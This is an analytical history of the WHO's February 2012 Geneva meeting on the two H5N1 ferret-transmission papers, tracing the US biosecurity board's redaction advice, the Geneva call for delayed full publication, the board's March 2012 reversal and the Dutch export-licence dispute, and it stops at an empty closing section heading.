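# The WHO's February 2012 meeting on the H5N1 papers and its call for full publication

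## The two H5N1 papers and the US advice to redact them, 2011 to January 2012

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to advise on two unpublished papers about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. The group preferred full publication after a delay. It rejected redaction, which a US advisory board had recommended three months earlier and which meant publishing the papers' conclusions without the methods and data needed to repeat the work. People still cite the meeting because two groups of experts read the same manuscripts and reached different conclusions. Six scientists who had sat on the US board wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) that they knew of no earlier case in which security concerns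 had led to redactions in a life-science paper.

### The virus and the two studies

Health officials had worried about H5N1 since 1997, when the first human cases appeared in Asia. According to Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing?*, the WHO had received reports of 602 human cases by the spring of 2012. Most of these people had caught the virus from birds, and it very rarely passed from one person to another. Officials feared this would change. About 60% of reported cases were fatal. Although that figure leaves out infections nobody noticed, a virus anywhere near as deadly that spread like seasonal flu could still cause a catastrophic pandemic.

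Whether H5N1 could ever gain that ability was an open question. The microbiologist Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, recalled in CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) that some people thought it never would because it had not done so in 15 years. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which first appeared in *Nature* in May 2012, reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a panel of experts in 2006 what flu research it should fund. The panel called for experiments on how bird flu might come to spread between people, and the NIH then funded several, including one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. The virologist Robert Webster, one of the panellists,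 said in the same article that the panel had considered laboratory safety closely but that dual-use concerns, about research whose results can serve good or harmful ends, "didn't really surface". *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* points out that both projects also fitted the WHO's own 2009 flu research agenda.

Researchers cannot run such experiments on people, so they use ferrets. Flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some respects, according to the WHO's report on the Geneva meeting, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Both groups produced viruses that spread between ferrets through the air. This partly answered the sceptics by showing that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals and that something similar might happen in nature. The experiments were proofs of principle and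 did not estimate how likely that was. Neither group had designed its study to measure how deadly its virus was or how readily it spread.

Fouchier's group had worked with H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka's had made a hybrid of H5N1 and a less dangerous flu virus. This difference mattered later, but in the autumn of 2011 the US board gave the same advice on both papers. It did not vote on them separately until March 2012, when it changed its position.

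### The board and its first review

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) grew out of the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The attacks prompted calls to limit the publication of research that terrorists could use, and scientists feared that the government would start censoring journals. Many of them backed an advisory board of scientists as a milder alternative, according to *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, a January 2012 *Nature* story carried by Scientific American. The board could look at a project only when the US health department asked it to. It had no legal authority to stop a paper or order changes (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

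By the end of 2011 the board had reviewed six papers. Two of them, in 2005, described how scientists had reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. The board accepted their publication but asked the authors to explain the benefits to public health. Keim later said he had some regrets about that decision and wished the board had had more time to make it.

Fouchier presented his H5N1 results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board had seen the work. He was soon telling reporters that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014) quotes this remark in its account of how the controversy grew. Fouchier's group had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group had submitted its paper to *Nature*.

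On 12 October the manuscripts began to reach eight board members by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review. They deliberated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, and recommended redaction on 21 November. The health department accepted the advice, passed it to the authors and the journals as a non-binding request, and announced it on 20 December.

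Keim (2012) told a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* that the board had been unanimous against full publication but had chosen redaction by a split vote. Accounts of the decision usually call it unanimous, which is true only of the rejection of full publication. Redaction was already the middle course within the board. Since no member wanted the papers published in full, the minority presumably wanted them withheld entirely. That is hard to reconcile with what Keim had told reporters in December, when he described a consensus that the main conclusion had to be published.

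Zimmer (2011), in *Should the new flu stay secret?*, printed the recommendations in full. The papers could include their conclusions, but not the experimental details and mutation data that would let others repeat the work. The authors were also to explain their aims, the possible benefits to public health and the safety measures they had taken.

### The argument for redaction

On 31 January 2012, 22 members of the board explained their advice in a *Science* article that the National Academies volume also reprints. They judged the risk to the public to be "of unusually high magnitude" and asked whether the knowledge could help someone make a virus that would cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They did not say how likely this was, and noted that any estimate must account for the intentions and abilities of people who wish to do harm, as well as how well prepared the public is. Their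 argument therefore depends on how bad the worst case would be, and a reader who thinks that case remote enough can accept every other step and still want the papers published. Keim told CIDRAP News that nobody knew exactly how dangerous the results were, only that they pointed in a very dangerous direction.

The members then considered the result separately from the methods. Governments most needed to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which a paper could report in a few sentences. The methods would mainly help people who wanted to repeat the work. The members therefore thought that publishing the result without the methods would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the risk.

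Another argument for redaction was that a journal could release withheld details later but could not take them back once it had printed them. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board, kept saying, "You can't unring a bell." Keim's argument was more modest. He expected the details to leak eventually, as the details of nuclear bombs had, and he wanted vaccine and drug developers to have a head start. On that view, redaction would only delay the spread of the details, and its value depended on how people used the delay.

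One member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, told *Nature* that redaction had at first struck him as a slippery slope, but that he changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the experiments. The Geneva meeting would treat that same ease as a reason why redaction could not work.

Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, rejected the recommendation. He told Zimmer that scientific papers exist so that others can duplicate their findings, and that nobody could infer from ferrets what the same changes would do in people. He also thought good ideas often come from unknown scientists who are new to a problem, and that they would be the least likely to be approved to read the full papers. Other critics thought the board had intervened far too late. The chemist Richard Ebright, who wanted such research stopped, called controls at the publication stage "utterly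 futile", and many scientists outside the two laboratories already knew the methods and results.

### An access system that did not exist

The board also recommended controlled access, in which the government would give the withheld details to approved people with a legitimate need for them. Laboratories that track H5N1 in birds would want to know which changes to look for, and vaccine developers might need the data too. The NIH announced on 20 December that the government was working on a mechanism for this, but flu researchers could not yet apply for access.

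John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had studied a very similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need a system for passing withheld information to vetted users. He said he had told the board this, but that it had no effect. Keim responded that designing such a system was "not our job" and might fall to the health department. The White House science adviser, John Holdren, later wrote to a congressman that the government had not needed one before, because the board had never advised against publishing part of a paper.

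US policy also left little room for redacting papers and giving the full text to a list of approved readers. Tu explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of basic research should be as open as possible, and the government should classify them where security rules out openness. Redaction with a list of approved readers does not fit either category. Tu also doubted that a list would exclude the people it was meant to exclude. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on Bruce Ivins, who had spent decades on anthrax research in US government laboratories and would have had a strong claim to a legitimate need for access. This is a serious objection to controlled access as a complete defence, but a weaker one to Keim's more modest aim of slowing things down, since a short list of readers still leaves fewer people with the recipe than an open journal does.

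By mid-January both journals and both groups of authors had accepted redaction on condition that a mechanism was created for sharing the omitted information with responsible scientists. Bruce Alberts, editor-in-chief of *Science*, supported the board's work but said his response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written, transparent plan for getting the information to every responsible scientist who asked for it. Philip Campbell, editor-in-chief of *Nature*, said it was essential for public health that flu researchers have the full details, and that he was discussing how to arrange this under the board's proposal. Fouchier's team disagreed with the advice but had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, one of its members said, and had already sent *Science* a new version. According to *US journal editor backs change to bird flu policy* (2012), the journals had been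 on track to print partial versions in March.

### The moratorium and the WHO's own interest

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary moratorium in a letter published jointly in *Science* and *Nature*. For 60 days they would do no work aimed at making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. The letter, which CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) quotes at length, did not mention holding back the two papers. Its signatories wanted to allow time for an international discussion and to reassure a public that had begun to worry about an accidental escape as much as about terrorism. Fouchier said "It's a pity that it has come to this" and admitted that he was also motivated by fear that a government might step in and stop the research.

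US agencies agreed to observe the pause. Osterholm welcomed it, but he called the timetable unrealistic in Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) because he thought 60 days was far too short for a workable international policy. The same day, the NIH said the WHO was organizing an international forum on the issue for the coming weeks.

The WHO had its own stake in the meeting it hosted. Late in 2006, Indonesia had refused to share its H5N1 samples with the organization, arguing that drug companies would use them to patent vaccines and medicines that Indonesians could not afford. Nearly four years of negotiation led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* says that member states adopted it unanimously in May 2011, only months before the H5N1 dispute began. Countries would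 share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and companies that received them would give something back, such as donated vaccine, and would pay half the running costs of the WHO's network of flu laboratories. Fidler and Gostin, in *The WHO Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, called it a landmark. But it depended a good deal on trust because, as they pointed out, it was not legally binding and said only that states "should" share.

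On 30 December 2011, ten days after the US announcement, the WHO issued a statement on the new research. It said it was "deeply concerned" about possible misuse but that such studies had to continue under proper conditions. It also cited the Framework, which requires laboratories that receive viruses through the WHO's network to work with scientists in the countries of origin and credit them. The WHO did not accuse Fouchier and Kawaoka of a breach, because they had received their samples before talks on the Framework began, but it insisted that the H5N1 research "must not undermine this major public health achievement".

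The statement took no position on redaction. But the Framework also says that laboratories should share genetic sequence data with the laboratory that supplied a virus, and the US board wanted to remove mutation data, among other details, from the papers. Murdock and Koepsell describe early concern that limits on the two papers would interfere with the Framework. A country that had supplied viruses might need US permission to read what scientists had learned from them. According to Scientific American's reconstruction, officials in Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, understood a decision to redact to mean that information would be withheld.

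## The Geneva meeting, 16 and 17 February 2012

According to its report on the Geneva meeting, which the National Academies reprint in full, the WHO asked participants for "practical, feasible, ad hoc solutions" to two problems: who should get access to the findings, and what should happen to the viruses the two groups had made. Keiji Fukuda, the WHO's assistant director-general for health security, had said beforehand, in remarks carried by KALW (2012), that the meeting would take up the more urgent and specific issues and leave the broader debate about such research to a later process.

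Participants went over how the virus samples had travelled from their countries of origin to the two laboratories, which agreements covered their use, and who had reviewed and overseen the projects. They read both papers under tight security, in full and in redacted form, which let them see what redaction would remove and how much of it an expert would miss. The researchers also gave short presentations.

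The Geneva panel had read the same manuscripts as the US board, but it also had information that the board had lacked in November. Kawaoka said that he and Fouchier had presented data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild, and that this had clarified the threat, but he would not give details because the discussions were confidential. Butler reported this the following week in a *Nature* story, *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. Anthony Fauci, who directed the US institute that had funded both studies, also mentioned new data after the meeting and said that long discussions had clarified matters.

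### Who was in the room

The WHO released the names on the opening day, and the blog Avian Flu Diary (2012) copied the list in full.

| Participants | Number |
|---|---|
| Fouchier, Kawaoka and Albert Osterhaus, Fouchier's head of department | 3 |
| Heads or members of WHO flu centres and reference laboratories | 7 |
| Editors from *Nature* and *Science* | 2 |
| Fauci, for the US funder | 1 |
| Keim, acting chair of the US board | 1 |
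| Jerome Singh, a South African specialist in ethics and health law | 1 |
| Officials and scientists from Indonesia (3), the Netherlands (2), Viet Nam (1) and France (1) | 7 |

Richard Webby, one of the WHO centre directors, missed the first day. Judging by the job titles on the participant list, nobody there worked for a defence, intelligence or police agency, and Keim was the only member of the US board.

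Fukuda called the meeting a "fact-finding, context-setting" exercise in comments reported by WAMC, and said the WHO had tried to invite people directly involved in the research, such as those doing or publishing it. As a result, many of the guests were flu virologists. The same criterion also brought in four people from Indonesia and Viet Nam, where H5N1 was killing people and poultry, while the US board had no members from either country.

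### The case against redaction

The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. It gave several reasons, and some were much better than others.

The plainest reason was that there was still no system for controlled access. People on both sides of the dispute confirmed this. Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said many people in the US government had worked very hard to find a way to get the details to the right readers but had met "all kinds of difficulties", according to AFP's *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check (Update)* (2012). Kenneth Berns, a geneticist on the US board, later told Holtcamp (2012), for *One Study, Two Paths*, that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that no agency had been willing to take on the job. But this only shows that nobody could set up a system quickly. The government had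 been trying for less than three months, and the Geneva group went on to recommend a delay with no end date, during which somebody could have kept trying. The WHO's report is not quite consistent, since it calls the practical problems "insurmountable" but suggests that such a mechanism might be worth creating for other research in the future.

Participants also argued that redaction would hide very little, because both groups had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. That is plausible, but a scientist who guessed the methods would still not have the results. How much this matters depends on who might misuse the papers. In *Divides emerge in US, world response to mutant flu* (Sheridan, 2012), Osterholm, of the US board, said he feared the "garage scientist" who just wanted to see whether it could be done. In the Science Media Centre's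 *expert reaction to ongoing debate concerning research on transmissibility of H5N1*, Andrew Easton of the University of Warwick said the work took too much technical skill for a terrorist in a garage. If Easton was right, redaction would achieve little, because most people capable of misusing the papers could manage without the missing details. If the threat was instead Osterholm's garage scientist, redaction would keep the details from people who could not have reconstructed them.

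Much of the information was already public. Jim Robertson, a virologist at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, told the Science Media Centre that most flu researchers would know the details of "at least" Fouchier's work from his conference talk. His remark applies more clearly to Fouchier's paper than to Kawaoka's. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, which was handling Kawaoka's paper, said after the meeting that the discussions had made clear how ineffective redaction and restricted distribution would be. A few weeks earlier he had agreed in principle to redact the paper, so the meeting seems to have changed his mind.

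The group also did not believe that the details would stay confidential if they were sent to everyone with a legitimate need for them, because those people worked in different kinds of organization all over the world. This is probably the best of the arguments, because the data would do the most good if every laboratory that tracks H5N1 had them, but each extra laboratory would make a leak more likely. Still, it counts mainly against controlled access as a permanent measure. Keim had never expected the details to stay secret forever and had only wanted to slow their spread.

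The group's consensus points also mention the "complexity of international and national legislation". Countries would have had to agree on security, who qualified for access, who ran the system and who was liable if it failed. Legislation soon became an obstacle. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had sat on the US board, writes in *H5N1* that the Dutch government invoked European export-control rules before the board looked at the papers again in March. But a government can presumably use export law against open publication as well as restricted sharing, so this difficulty did not obviously favour publishing in full. Two years later, Ehrlich still believed there had to be a way to share sensitive results with trusted researchers.

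Finally, surveillance laboratories needed the genetic data that redacted papers would leave out. The group therefore judged that publishing the full papers later would do more for public health than urgently publishing part of them (UN News, *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks*, 2012).

The lawyer David Fidler, who had written about the PIP Framework, immediately asked how the group could agree to hold the research back for an unspecified time if the need was urgent. In *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research*, he added that no report of the meeting indicated whether anyone would share the sensitive details with H5N1 surveillance laboratories in the meantime. The group set no limit on the delay, which could be defended as better than getting useless papers immediately only if useful ones followed within a few months. The journals could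 also have printed the redacted versions in March, as they had planned, and the full ones later.

Even if all these arguments succeed, they would show only that nobody could make redaction work in early 2012, not that publication was safe. Someone could accept them all and still tell the journals to hold both papers until an access system existed, or to hold them for good. The case for publication also requires a judgement about the risk of publishing.

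The majority did make such a judgement. Fauci described it to Denise Grady of *The New York Times*, whose story reappeared as TRANSCEND Media Service's *Despite Safety Worries, Work on Deadly Flu to Be Released* (2012). He said most of the group felt that the "real and present danger" of similar viruses in the wild far outweighed any theoretical risk that terrorists would use this one. They may have been right, but the WHO's report gives no estimate of the chance of misuse and doesn't explain how the group weighed it, perhaps understandably, since the organizers had set the wider questions aside. The comparison is also slightly flawed, because a large natural danger is a reason to publish only to the extent that publishing would reduce it, and the group had no figure for that reduction either.

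### What the group agreed

The consensus points, which the WHO posted on its website straight after the meeting, were more cautious than most of the headlines. The group expressed "a preference, from a public health perspective, for full disclosure", but it also noted "significant social concerns" and set two conditions. Before the papers came out, there had to be a communications plan to help the public understand the studies and the reasons for publishing them, and a review of the biosafety and biosecurity aspects of the new knowledge. The group did not say who would decide that the conditions had been met, or which review findings would count against publication.

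The group also wanted the moratorium to continue until the relevant authorities had set the conditions for further work, which it said they should do urgently. It thought other H5N1 research should continue. The modified viruses would stay in the two secure laboratories that already held them, neither of which had a record of safety breaches in storing them. Participants saw no point in destroying viruses that might be useful for research and surveillance. The group also said that future projects should involve the countries that had supplied the viruses, in line with the PIP Framework.

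The meeting set no dates. Fukuda told reporters that he hoped it would all take "a matter of months" (CIDRAP News, *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, 2012). Reuters reported that Alberts thought publication was unlikely to take years. The headline "Publish in full... someday", over the Los Angeles Times' *WHO on bird flu research*, described the agreement best of any that week.

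### Who did not agree

Keim and Fauci did not support full publication. At the closing briefing, Fukuda told reporters that the group had reached consensus on every major point except full publication. Fauci described the group's view as "not unanimous, but a very strong consensus", and said that the United States was not part of that consensus.

Fauci and Keim repeated their objections when speaking to *Science*, whose report MDedge quoted in *WHO Trumps U.S. Plan for H5N1 Flu*. Fauci stood by the US board's recommendations, and Keim was "disappointed". A few days later, CIDRAP News described Keim's reaction to the meeting as mixed, in an item listed by the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2012). "Trumps" is too strong a word in the MDedge headline, since the Geneva group and the US board could only advise. Fukuda said Fauci had spoken for "others from the U.S." as well as himself. Six of the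 22 worked at American institutions, but one of them, Kawaoka, was pleased with the outcome, so it is not clear how many people Fauci spoke for.

The record is less clear on redaction. According to Fukuda, the experts agreed unanimously that nobody could quickly set up a system for controlled access to the redacted details. Fidler thought it unclear whether the American participants had agreed. He pointed out that they could have done so and still opposed publishing the papers in full. But that would have left Keim and Fauci in an uncomfortable position, because without controlled access, the board's advice meant that laboratories watching for a pandemic would not get the details either.

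Some later accounts omit the dissent. Holtcamp wrote that June that the meeting had culminated in a letter calling for full publication, signed by 22 scientists and officials from 11 nations. The group actually produced a set of consensus points and then a report. By her account, Keim and Fauci would have signed a demand that they opposed. Her count of nations is also doubtful, because the participants came from ten countries, or 11 if one counts Hong Kong separately from China.

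### Complaints about the guest list

Many people objected that the WHO had invited the wrong people. KCUR's *The 'WHO's Who' Of Virologists Meet To Talk Bird Flu In Geneva* (2012) drew attention on the first day to the closed doors and the number of virologists. Afterwards, an unnamed scientist close to the US board told Reuters that "flu people who have a vested interest" in such work had dominated the meeting, and that Keim "got the hell beat out of him". His account of the discussion may not be reliable, since he was anonymous and sympathised with the losing side, but anyone can check his point about the membership against the list of participants.

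The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman made the same complaint more carefully. In *The H5N1 Debate Needs Respectful Dialogue, Not “Education” or One-Sided Advocacy*, Sandman (2012) saw nothing wrong with a meeting of flu scientists and health officials, which he called "one side's caucus", as long as nobody mistook it for a negotiation between all sides. He also thought the WHO could not act as an umpire, because it had its virus-sharing agreement to protect.

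Fouchier more or less conceded the point about membership. "This was a group of experts on influenza research," he said when the meeting ended, adding that they needed to consult the broader scientific community.

Flu virologists are well placed to judge whether a colleague could fill in the gaps in a redacted paper and whether surveillance laboratories could use the data, so their agreement on those questions counts for a good deal. But they have no special knowledge of how likely anyone is to misuse the results, and the majority relied on a judgement about this when they went from rejecting redaction to favouring publication. The charge of vested interest does not fit everyone. Fauci's institute had paid for both studies, yet he was one of the two people who declined to back their full publication. Alberts thought the US board had been too American for a problem of this kind and hoped that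 the Geneva meeting would lead to an international version of it.

Sandman also feared that the WHO meant its communications plan to "educate" the public out of its concerns, a strategy known in his field as "decide – announce – defend" and one that he considered thoroughly discredited. He argued that how safe is safe enough is a question of values for society as a whole, and that experts with "a horse in the race" should not settle it as though it were a matter of science. The wording of the consensus points gives him some support, because the plan was to explain "the rationale for their publication", which assumes that the decision to publish had already been made. Alberts said the delay was understandable because of a "great scare" that people had whipped up among the public, which was the sort of language Sandman had in mind. Sandman also noticed that scientists who wanted restrictions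 nearly always thought that ferrets were a good model for people and that few human H5N1 cases had gone undiagnosed, while scientists who opposed restrictions nearly always thought the opposite on both points. These are separate scientific questions, so he suspected that both sides were choosing scientific claims to support their positions.

### A first step

Ebright, one of the harshest critics of the experiments, agreed with the Geneva majority about redaction but disagreed with it about nearly everything else. He had already dismissed controls at the publication stage, and he told Butler that restricting the papers now would gain little and that strict rules on biosafety, biosecurity and oversight were much more urgent.

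The meeting left those rules to others. One participant, Didier Houssin, who headed a French agency that evaluates research, wanted the promised review to consider whether such work should be limited to laboratories with the highest biosafety rating, a restriction Canada had just imposed. The two groups' laboratories were one level below, and Houssin said safety at that level varied widely from place to place. He also warned that a worldwide rule would curtail the research, since only a few dozen laboratories had the top rating.

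Fidler and other experts complained to Butler that the meeting had not examined the overall risks and benefits of the research or how similar projects should be overseen. Fukuda replied that Geneva was only a first step and that later meetings, with wider participation, would do this. This fairly answers the complaint about scope, and he had said the same before the meeting began. It justifies the order of events less well, because the group listed a discussion of the scientific and societal issues among its next steps but did not make it a condition of publication. The journals could therefore have met both conditions and printed the papers before the wider discussion took place.

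Fidler also doubted that the meeting had broken the deadlock. He thought everyone was back where they had started, with the papers and the research both on hold because flu scientists and the US government disagreed. But the compromise many people had expected, redaction with controlled access, no longer looked possible. He thought most participants had agreed to wait in the hope that the US government would change its mind. It had some reason to, since it could not stop full publication and could not expect much more support from a larger international meeting.

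According to Sheridan, at the end of February the United States endorsed only the longer moratorium from the Geneva package. Campbell had said that *Nature* intended to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. Alberts had welcomed the Geneva outcome on the day, but later told a meeting in Washington that he still meant to follow the US board's advice if the government could find a way to give the details to those who needed them. At the same meeting, Fauci announced that the board would reconvene to look at the new data.

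## The second US review, publication and the later record, March 2012 to 2026

The US board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, six weeks after the Geneva meeting, and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's once he had clarified some scientific points. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the health department reconvened the board because the authors had presented unpublished data and clarified important points in Geneva, and had since revised both manuscripts.

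The meeting began at 7 a.m. on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Members read the new manuscripts in silence for two hours while about 60 officials and non-voting members watched. They later questioned the authors, and Scientific American reports that Fouchier's questioning lasted two hours. They also received unpublished field data on H5N1 and a classified security briefing, and Ehrlich adds that they heard the views of the Dutch and Japanese governments.

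The Geneva meeting clarified, among other things, that the modified viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which not everyone had understood before. People most feared a virus that was both deadly and able to spread through the air, so this made the worst case look less severe.

### The majority and the six

The majority concluded that nobody could use either paper to cause serious harm in the near future. In their view, the changes the papers described did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Given the new field data, they also thought that knowing about these changes might help laboratories judge which animal viruses were most threatening and help officials choose strains for vaccines, though they admitted that scientists still had to validate these ideas. They worried that other countries would become less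 willing to cooperate with the United States if it seemed to be withholding useful health information.

Board members said they would oppose open publication only if someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk, or if the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. Their January article had relied mostly on how bad the worst case would be, but in March the majority put more weight on how soon and how easily someone could cause it.

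The board attached a limit to its majority vote on Fouchier's paper. It said that he should not add anything that would let someone make a virus with both properties, and that such information would need further consideration.

The six dissenters had read the same revised paper, but they thought that Fouchier's modified viruses did spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the natural virus they came from, and that someone could therefore soon misuse the details. They accepted Kawaoka's paper because he had used less dangerous strains.

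The dissenters were also less hopeful about surveillance. H5N1 might evolve differently in nature than it had in the laboratory, and too much attention to the laboratory changes could then distract people from more important ones. They also pointed out that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. They did not deny that the data might be useful one day, but doubted that the full benefits would come soon.

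Oddly, 18 experts spent two days on a paper, with its author there to answer questions, and still disagreed about whether it described a deadly virus. Keim said even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy about this.

### Full publication or nothing

Before the vote, Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board that export-control and freedom-of-information laws in other countries made it impossible to set up controlled access quickly. Members also heard that such a system might endanger the PIP Framework. They came to understand that redaction was no longer a real option, so they could only recommend publishing Fouchier's paper in full or not at all.

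Both the majority and the minority on the board still wanted a controlled-access system for future cases. The board expected that researchers would "in the very near future" produce results that should go only to approved readers, and it urged the government to build the system without delay. Keim and several other members told *Nature* in May that they would still have preferred controlled access for the H5N1 papers.

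On the first day of the meeting, the government published a new policy on dual-use research that kept redaction as an option for future cases, even though it was telling the board that redaction would not work in this one. Holtcamp explains that if a researcher could not produce an acceptable plan for managing a project's risks, the funding agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or withhold funding.

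### Osterholm's letter

Michael Osterholm, who had voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's, thought the NIH had steered the board. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official who oversaw it, that the agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Somebody leaked the letter, and Maher set out its main complaints in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Osterholm wrote that most of the experts at the meeting did this kind of research and had an interest in the result. He had suggested several disinterested scientists, but the NIH had not invited them. Nobody who did front-line flu surveillance was there, though speakers claimed better surveillance as one of the papers' main benefits. He also called the classified briefing incomplete and "useless", but said it had influenced many of his colleagues.

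Osterholm thought removing redaction as an option had only "kicked the can down the road". Fouchier had told the meeting about a further, unpublished result, and Osterholm expected it to cause the same argument again.

Patterson replied on 25 April. KFF Health News' *NIH Responds To Criticism Over Handling Of Controversial Bird Flu Studies* (2012) reported that she denied the NIH had planned the agenda to reach a predetermined outcome. *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), published by Osterholm's own research centre, CIDRAP, reported that she answered him point by point, saying that some of his claims rested partly on misunderstandings and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

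Osterholm's complaint about procedure is weaker if he let the draft agenda pass. That would not affect his more important complaint, about surveillance experts, who were best placed to assess the benefit the majority relied on. The board reported consulting public-health officials and security specialists, so the dispute may partly have been over who counted as the right experts. David Relman, a microbiologist who also voted against Fouchier's paper, separately called the process unbalanced and said he had not had enough time to assess new data that other scientists had not yet reviewed.

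The NIH had funded both studies, ran the board, and funded the research of many of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, said that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but that he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea that his institute would punish members for their votes "preposterous". Ehrlich later proposed replacing the board with an independent presidential commission, which would limit a funding agency's role in discussing research it had paid for.

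### Why the board changed its mind

The vote on Kawaoka's paper is easier to explain. Redaction was unavailable for his paper too, but nobody voted to withhold it, and even Osterholm supported publication. The members must have come to think that the paper was not very dangerous. The clarifications explain some of this change. But the board had known in the autumn that Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid, so part of the change probably came from considering the two papers separately.

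New facts explain less of the vote on Fouchier's paper. Relman said he had seen no new data that made the virus look less transmissible or less dangerous, and the 12 members who disagreed with him were not very confident. The loss of redaction as an option probably mattered more. In November every member had opposed full publication, and some still preferred controlled access after the March vote. If three of the 12 had wanted redaction and been able to vote for it, full publication would have had nine votes out of 18 and no majority. Nobody outside the board can tell whether this would have happened, because Keim, who preferred controlled access, would not reveal how he voted, and the others who shared his preference may have been among the six who voted against publication.

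The majority did not list Geneva's preference for full publication among its reasons, but the WHO still influenced the result. The authors were able to explain their work at the Geneva meeting, which gave the health department a reason to reopen the case. One of the arguments against redaction was based on the WHO's virus-sharing agreement, and the majority's worry about international cooperation resembled the WHO's own. On this evidence, the meeting had more effect by bringing out new information and making redaction look diplomatically harmful than by recommending publication.

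### The Dutch export licence

The US government accepted the board's advice on 20 April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier's paper was delayed because the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop him from sending his revised manuscript to *Science*, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. A spokeswoman for *Science* told Bloomberg News, in remarks repeated by HealthDay, that the journal would not set a publication date until Dutch regulators had decided.

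Fouchier applied for a licence under protest. The Dutch government granted it at the end of April, and *Science* published the paper in June. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court over whether he had needed a licence. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in July 2015, so it did not settle whether a scientist needs a government's permission to send such a paper to a foreign journal.

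The Netherlands could have legally barred Fouchier from sending his paper to *Science* by refusing the export licence, whatever the WHO and the US board advised. Neither body had that power. Collins had described export law to the board as an obstacle to controlled access, but in this case it delayed full publication.

### What happened to the Geneva conditions

The Geneva group had asked for a review of biosafety and biosecurity before the papers came out, but this condition was at best half met when the journals published. The WHO consulted scientific groups and experts in human and animal health, but it published the resulting guidance only in July 2012, after both papers had appeared. The US board had partly filled the gap in March, when it found that both groups had worked under rigorous safety conditions. But it also said that qualified people should review the biosafety rules in case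 modified viruses needed stricter ones.

The guidance was one page long. According to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* (2012), the WHO told laboratories to follow existing standards and work under strict national oversight, and told those that could not control the risks to avoid the modified viruses. Governments were to approve the laboratories and could choose different safety measures. This did not settle whether such work should be limited to laboratories with the highest safety rating, a question Didier Houssin had raised in Geneva.

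The WHO held the wider discussion that Fukuda had promised, a consultation on dual-use research, in Geneva in February 2013, eight months after *Science* published Fouchier's paper. Flu researchers had ended their moratorium in January 2013, a year after it began, in a statement signed by the original 39 researchers and one more. They wrote that anyone with approval from their government and institution had "a public health responsibility to resume this important work".

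The Geneva group had wanted the moratorium to last until the authorities had set conditions for further research. Some countries had set them by January 2013, but the United States had not. Collins and Fauci said that researchers with US funding, including those working abroad, had agreed to wait for the health department's new rules. The rules came on 21 February, so US-funded scientists waited as long as the Geneva group had wanted, even though the general moratorium had ended earlier.

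Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, objected that flu researchers had ended the moratorium themselves and that their decision did not reflect the views of funders, governments or international organizations. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022) includes this objection in its history of the dispute, along with some of his other questions, such as who would be liable if a virus escaped. People had made a very similar complaint about the Geneva guest list. The complaint applies less to the US rules, because the researchers did not write them, although the department that did had also funded the original experiments.

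### Benefits and harms since publication

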